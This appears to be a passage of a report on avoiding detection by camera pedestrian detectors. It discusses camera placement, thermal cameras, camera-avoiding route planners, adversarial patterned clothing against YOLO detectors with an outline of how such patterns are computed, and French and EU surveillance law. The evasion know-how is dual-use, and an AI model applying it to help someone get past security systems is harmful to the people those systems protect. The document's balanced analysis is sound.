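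A narrower lens also makes people larger in the image, but it covers less ground. Narrowing the earlier example camera's view from 90° to 45° reduces the width it covers at 35 metres from 70 metres to 29. Part of the street may then be out of view, which makes it an ordinary blind spot.

There is no single best camera height. The experiment by Shams and colleagues shows how the effect can reverse. These are YOLOv3's scores for the person standing 10 metres away, averaged over the eight body angles:

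| Conditions | Camera at 0.6 m | Camera at 1.8 m | Camera at 2.4 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Morning | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

The highest camera gave the lowest score in the laboratory but the highest score in the morning. The experiment used only one person and camera heights below those of most street cameras, so operators can't rely on it to decide where to mount a camera. It is safer to try a few positions on site with a temporary mast and count the misses at each. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) also reports higher detection scores and better tracking after calibrating the camera, which normally means measuring its lens and position so that software can correct for them.

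Camera direction can also matter. A camera pointed along a pavement mostly captures people from the front or back, while one pointed across it captures them from the side. The large European test by Khoshkdahan and colleagues suggests a modest benefit from pointing the camera along the pavement. However, people walking along the line of sight hide one another more, and the far end of the pavement is farther from the camera.

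A second camera can cover the first one's weak areas. Suppose the first detects 70% of people at some spot, the second detects 60%, and their errors are independent. If the system reports anyone found by either camera, it finds 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 88%. But if each camera wrongly reports someone at an empty spot 5% of the time, the pair does so almost 10% of the time. Requiring both cameras to agree would reduce false alarms to 0.25%, but it would also reduce detections to 42%, which is lower than either camera achieves alone.

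The best position for the second camera depends on the cause of the weakness. If the cause is distance, the second camera can go at the opposite end of the street. On a street 60 metres long, nobody would then be more than about 30 metres from the nearer camera. But someone crossing the street would be side-on to both. A camera at a right angle to the first would see that person from the front or back, and would probably also see past the pole that blocks the first camera's view. The operator can also use L-PET to compute the easiest path through the scene, then point the new camera at that path.

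To combine the two views, the operator has to put up a second pole, synchronise the cameras, map both pictures onto one ground plan and repeat the measurements whenever either camera moves. The extra camera also records more of everyone who passes, most of whom are not trying to avoid detection.

### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras suit weak areas caused by darkness, because they record the heat that people and objects give off and so work without street lighting and are unaffected by headlight glare. They do not help with weak areas caused by poles, and they may not help with those caused by distance, because faraway people appear small on infrared sensors too.

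Thermal cameras have weak areas too. On a summer afternoon, the pavement can be about as warm as the people on it, which makes them stand out less. Ordinary glass blocks most heat radiation, so a thermal camera can't detect someone behind the wall of a glass bus shelter. Pairing the thermal camera with an ordinary one would cover many of these cases, but the operator has to align the two images and train a detector on both.

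*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) considers separately how adding a thermal channel improves detection and how it worsens calibration. A detector could therefore find more people at night while its scores became less reliable as probabilities. An operator who adds a thermal camera should set a new threshold using labelled footage from both warm and cold nights.

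## What going undetected does for privacy

A camera still films a walker who follows a minimum-confidence path, even if the detector never reports them. How much privacy the walker gains depends on what the system would have done with a detection and on who can access the recording.

### Filmed, detected, tracked, identified

A camera system can process a passer-by in up to four stages:

| Stage | What the operator gets | If the detector misses the walker |
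| --- | --- | --- |
| Filming | Pictures of the walker | No change |
| Detection | A box and a confidence score in a frame | No box |
| Tracking | A series of boxes that shows the walker's route | No track, or one with gaps |
| Identification | A name, or a match with other pictures of the same person | Often no attempt |

Many programs that analyse street video rely on the boxes a detector draws around pedestrians. A people counter adds up the boxes, and an intrusion alarm checks whether one lies inside a forbidden area. Tracking software crops the image inside each box and compares the crops to follow someone from camera to camera. These programs can't count, flag or follow a pedestrian who has no box.

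This protects privacy because nobody could watch all the video. Shams and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 22,000 street cameras in Tokyo, which would produce about 528,000 hours of video a day. If one person could follow ten screens, the city would need 2,200 people watching at any moment. CNIL, the French data protection authority, has warned that automated analysis changes the nature of video systems because it can lead to the processing of personal data on a massive scale. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, quotes this warning.

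Identification does not always depend on the pedestrian detector, though. Face recognition systems usually have a separate face detector, which may find someone whose body is behind a low wall but whose face is visible. People who arrive by car also pass number-plate readers. French authorities may now keep plate readings for a year, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a summary of a new security law by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net.

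A missed detection can even reduce someone's privacy. Some organisations use software to blur the people in their video before publishing it, and the software can only blur the people it detects. A pedestrian in a low-confidence area might be the only person left unblurred.

### What remains on the recording

Shams and colleagues write that pedestrians might worry about street cameras because operators often stream footage on the internet without the consent of the people in it and may store it on insecure servers. L-PET solves neither problem, because the walker is still visible in the live stream and the stored video even when the detector misses them. However, if a camera saves video only when its software detects something, a miss could keep the walker off the recording. This works only if the software detects nobody else at the time, which is unlikely on a busy street.

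An operator who stores video can search it again for people the detector missed, using a lower detection threshold, a retrained detector or a large model that is too slow for live use. Tracking software can also run backwards, from a clear view of a walker late in a crossing to the moment they entered the picture. Changing the detector's settings may be enough on its own, since L-BAT nearly doubled RTMDet's true positive rate on the street recordings.

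The risk lasts as long as the operator keeps the video. French law lets operators keep ordinary recordings for no more than a month, but CNIL gives a retention period of one year for recordings of alerts from the software used at the 2024 Olympics. Going undetected, and so not setting off an alert, could therefore have cut the time a filmed person stayed on file from a year to a month.

Investigators can also search recordings by eye. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) reports that, after looting during protests in October 2026, the French interior minister was determined to trace the looters image by image. The law did not allow automated event detection at those marches, so taking a path that avoids such software would have made no difference.

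### Routes that avoid the cameras

The most thorough protection is to stay out of view of cameras. In 2001 an activist group called the Institute for Applied Autonomy released iSee, a web page where users clicked two points on a map and received a route that avoided known cameras. The camera locations came from a separate project that had mapped cameras in New York (IAA Operative, 2001, *iSee*).

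Sintonen, Turtiainen and colleagues (2021), in *OSRM-CCTV*, describe a more detailed route planner, based on the free map OpenStreetMap. It prepares the map and plans a route in these steps:

1. It reads a list of cameras with the position, range, angle of view and direction of each.
2. It marks the ground each camera covers, as a full circle or a slice of one.
3. It replaces each nearby street, which the map stores as a line with no width, with three parallel lines for the left, middle and right. A walker can then pass a camera that covers only one side.
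4. It marks every point where one of these lines enters or leaves a camera's view.
5. In privacy mode, it refuses any route through those points. In safety mode, it favours routes through them, for people who would rather be on camera, for example when walking at night.

Privacy mode never routes a walker past a camera on its list, so it presumably finds no route if the destination is in view of one. It depends entirely on that list, and Sintonen and colleagues warn that accurate, current data on cameras' lenses and directions is usually unavailable. They guarantee neither privacy nor safety. They mapped 450 cameras in the Finnish city of Jyväskylä and trained software to spot cameras in street-level pictures, with an accuracy of up to 98.7%. Larger cities take much more work to map. In 2021, volunteers for Amnesty International tagged 15,280 cameras at junctions in just three boroughs of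 New York, and any such count goes out of date as owners add and move cameras.

The range in the first step can be the distance at which the camera can see anything at all, detect a face, or, at the shortest, recognise a face. With the shortest range, a "private" route may cross ground where a camera films and detects the walker, but from too far away to recognise them. People who use such a planner therefore need to know which of the four stages it helps them avoid.

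*CCTV-Exposure* (Turtiainen, Costin and Hämäläinen, 2022) measures exposure after a walk, rather than planning a route, by comparing a GPS record with a map of cameras. In a sample result, a 1,539-metre route passed two cameras. The walker was in range for 2.7% of the distance (41 metres) but 5.1% of the time (57 seconds), because they moved more slowly there.

Both cameras had an assumed range of only 10 metres. For someone walking in a straight line directly past a camera, a range of 50 metres would make the exposed stretch five times as long and might bring other cameras into range. A low percentage therefore means little unless the assumed range is realistic. The method also requires a precise record of where someone has been, which is itself sensitive. Turtiainen and colleagues advise users to remove personal details from the file first.

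### Clothing that confuses the detector

Someone who has to pass a camera can wear or carry a pattern designed to lower the detector's score. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a printed square held in front of the body could hide a person from YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3.

A program computes such a pattern by first pasting random colours over the people in many photographs and running the detector on the results. It calculates how a small change in each part of the pattern would affect the detector's scores, adjusts the colours to lower them, and repeats this many times. Varying the pattern's size, angle and brightness between repetitions makes it more likely to work once printed.

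Computing a pattern that hides a person from a detector normally requires the detector's internal weights, but someone can wear a shirt printed with a pattern that somebody else computed. The wearer needs no expertise, only some reason to believe that the pattern works on the detector they want to avoid. The pattern may fail on a different network, and an operator can counter known patterns by training a detector on pictures of them.

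The network also has to receive the pattern in enough detail. With the earlier example lens, a print 40 centimetres wide is 38 pixels wide in the picture at 10 metres and 11 at 35 metres. If the software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide, those widths fall to 13 and 4 pixels. Four pixels can't show much of a pattern, although the wearer's score may already be low at that distance. A print on the chest is also hidden from behind and hard to see from the side.

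Unusual clothing can draw attention from people nearby, whereas someone following a path planned to avoid detection may look like any other pedestrian. Masks can also be illegal. France has banned face coverings in public since 2011, with some exceptions.

The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the walker needs | What it can prevent | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route around cameras | A current camera map and a way round | Filming and all later stages | Unlisted camera, or destination in view |
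| Patterned clothing | A pattern that works on the detector | Detection and the steps that rely on it | Different detector, long distance, pattern out of sight |
| Path through weak areas | Footage, the detector's design and freedom to move | Detection and the steps that rely on it | Changed light or settings, second camera |

A walker can stay off the recording only by taking a route around the cameras, which is impossible when they have to cross a square that is entirely in view. Clothing is more useful in places the walker has not studied beforehand, because it does not require a map of the scene.

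### The attacker and the pedestrian

The 2024 DEF CON summary presented the path method as an "evasion attack" that a "malicious actor", such as a criminal or terrorist, could use. The 2025 paper presents it as a privacy-enhancing technique for a "privacy-concerned pedestrian". Shams and colleagues hope that L-BAT will force people to use costlier and more sophisticated methods, but any effect it has would apply to privacy-concerned pedestrians as much as to criminals.

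The method suits a single crossing better than everyday privacy. If a planned path gives a 50% chance of going undetected on each crossing, a commuter who crosses ten times has only about a 0.1% chance of never being detected, assuming the results are independent. About half of the commuter's crossings would still go undetected, which is useful if they mainly want to limit how much data the system holds about them. It is less useful if one detection is enough to reveal that they visit a particular clinic.

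Operators want reliable detection because their staff can't watch every screen. In a Senate debate on extending automated video analysis in France, Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez called it an indispensable tool that alerts staff when something abnormal happens in an area, according to Public Sénat, the Senate's television channel. Low-confidence areas also affect people who never chose to be in them. Someone who wanders onto a railway track at a poorly covered spot may trigger no alert. Even a person who values privacy may want cameras to detect them at night, which is why Sintonen and colleagues built a safety mode.

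In the same debate, Thomas Dossus, a Green senator, called the extension a step towards generalised surveillance. Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie, one of the two senators behind the earlier report on the trial, objected that its results had been too poor to justify the extension.

Pedestrians can have lawful reasons to avoid cameras. IAA Operative's announcement mentions visiting a psychiatrist and going to a job interview without a current employer's knowledge. According to the announcement, a 1990s Hull University study of British camera operators found that black people were 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to be watched as their share of the population would suggest, and that operators targeted one woman in ten for voyeuristic reasons.

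These figures are old and come to us through a campaign, but they point to a limit of L-PET. In the Hull study, human operators chose whom to watch, so a path that avoided detection by software would have protected nobody. Such a path could help today in a control room where staff look only at the screens that software flags. It would not prevent the misuse of recordings. IAA Operative gives the example of *Caught in the Act*, a video that a British producer released in 1996 using footage bought from security firms, shops and local authorities.

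Calling the method "privacy-enhancing" or an "attack" therefore overstates what it does. It does not stop footage from being streamed or stolen. An intruder could not depend on it to get past a security system, because their chance of going undetected would be as uncertain as anyone else's, and the police would still have a recording.

### The other people in the footage

To plan a walk that avoids detection, a person has to analyse video of strangers. One of Shams and colleagues' maps is based on about 7,200 frames. If each frame showed 20 people, the detector would draw up to 144,000 boxes around them. Unlike the researchers, a private individual would probably have no ethics board overseeing the work.

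The walker could make the process less intrusive by not storing video. A heatmap requires only the positions and scores of the boxes, so a program could read a live stream, update the map's two grids after each frame and delete the frame immediately. The finished map would show where people tend to walk and how the detector scores them, but not their faces or clothing. However, the walker would have no video to use in checking the map for mistakes, such as a mannequin detected as a person.

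Few people could use the method, since it takes some programming skill, the footage and knowledge of the detector. They would also have to be able to walk the path. A wheelchair user can't follow one that crosses a high kerb, and a parent with young children may not want to take a detour through a crowd. The people whom operators watch most closely may not have the skills and freedom to avoid detection.

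Someone could publish ready-made maps of low-confidence areas, much as iSee offered ready-made routes. That would help more people, but operators could also use the maps to retrain the detector or move a camera. Limits on what operators may do with their video protect passers-by regardless of their skill at avoiding detection.

### What EU law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to video in which people are identifiable, whether or not software detects them. An operator needs a legal basis for filming, must inform the public and may keep the footage only as long as its purpose requires. Police investigations come under a separate directive with similar principles. An undetected pedestrian therefore has the same rights over the recording as everyone else in it, including the right to ask for a copy, with some exceptions.

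The GDPR distinguishes between detecting a person and identifying them. It gives special protection to biometric data, such as facial measurements that let software recognise a particular person. Using such data to identify someone is illegal unless a listed exception applies. A box with a confidence score is not biometric data in itself, because it indicates only that a person is probably there.

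The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, for example by comparing the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious and specific threat, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Even then, national law must permit the use, and police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

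The ban does not cover software that only counts pedestrians or reports that someone has entered a closed area. It also does not cover identification from stored video, which the Act treats as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems are still being phased in. A separate ban covers building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras.

EU law regulates filming in general and restricts identification much more heavily, but it has few rules specifically about detecting that a person is present. L-PET works at the detection stage, so it may protect someone from identification by a system that must detect a person before identifying them. However, the legal limits on identification apply even when the detector finds them.

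A walker who downloads a public stream to make a map may also come under the GDPR. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same exemption in an earlier law did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. It is unclear whether the GDPR's exemption covers someone who analyses a stream for their own use.

### France's 2026 law on algorithmic video

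The 2023 French law behind the Olympics trial allowed software that detects events without identifying people, but only at large sporting, cultural and recreational gatherings. It bans facial recognition and other biometric identification, as well as automatic matching with other files.

The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament extended it to the end of 2027 and then, through the RIPOST security law of 18 August 2026, to 31 December 2030. The final text adopted by the Assemblée nationale still limits the trial's purpose to preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. But operators may now also use the software in and around buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to those risks, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances.

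The interior minister must name these places in a decree, which Clubic reported was still awaited in October 2026. Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reports that the transport minister mentioned airports, the Gare du Nord in Paris and Marseille's Saint-Charles station as possible sites.

The maximum length of an authorisation depends on the place:

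| Place | Maximum authorisation |
| --- | --- |
| Large event and its surroundings | One month, renewable |
| Listed site in exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| Listed site at permanent risk | Three months, renewable |

Parliament had wanted authorisations for sites at permanent risk to last as long as the camera permit, which can be five years. The Conseil constitutionnel, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld most of the law in August, as La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* reports, but limited these authorisations to three months at a time.

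La Quadrature du Net argues that repeated renewals could still make the surveillance almost permanent. It also objects that the authorities interpret the risk of terrorism or serious harm very broadly, having used it to justify the software at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. The law does require them to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer apply. The protection this gives will depend on how closely they examine each renewal.

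Outside these places and events, a French city can't use such software unless a law authorises it. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, sided with CNIL against the city of Nice and ruled that no law authorised the systematic algorithmic analysis of its camera footage. An ordinary French street should therefore have no such system for a pedestrian to evade. At a listed station, going undetected could spare a pedestrian from triggering an alert and being kept on file for longer, but the software isn't allowed to identify them in any case.

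These limits help only if operators respect them. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops still use software that analyses customers' movements, although both the Conseil d'État and CNIL have found it illegal.
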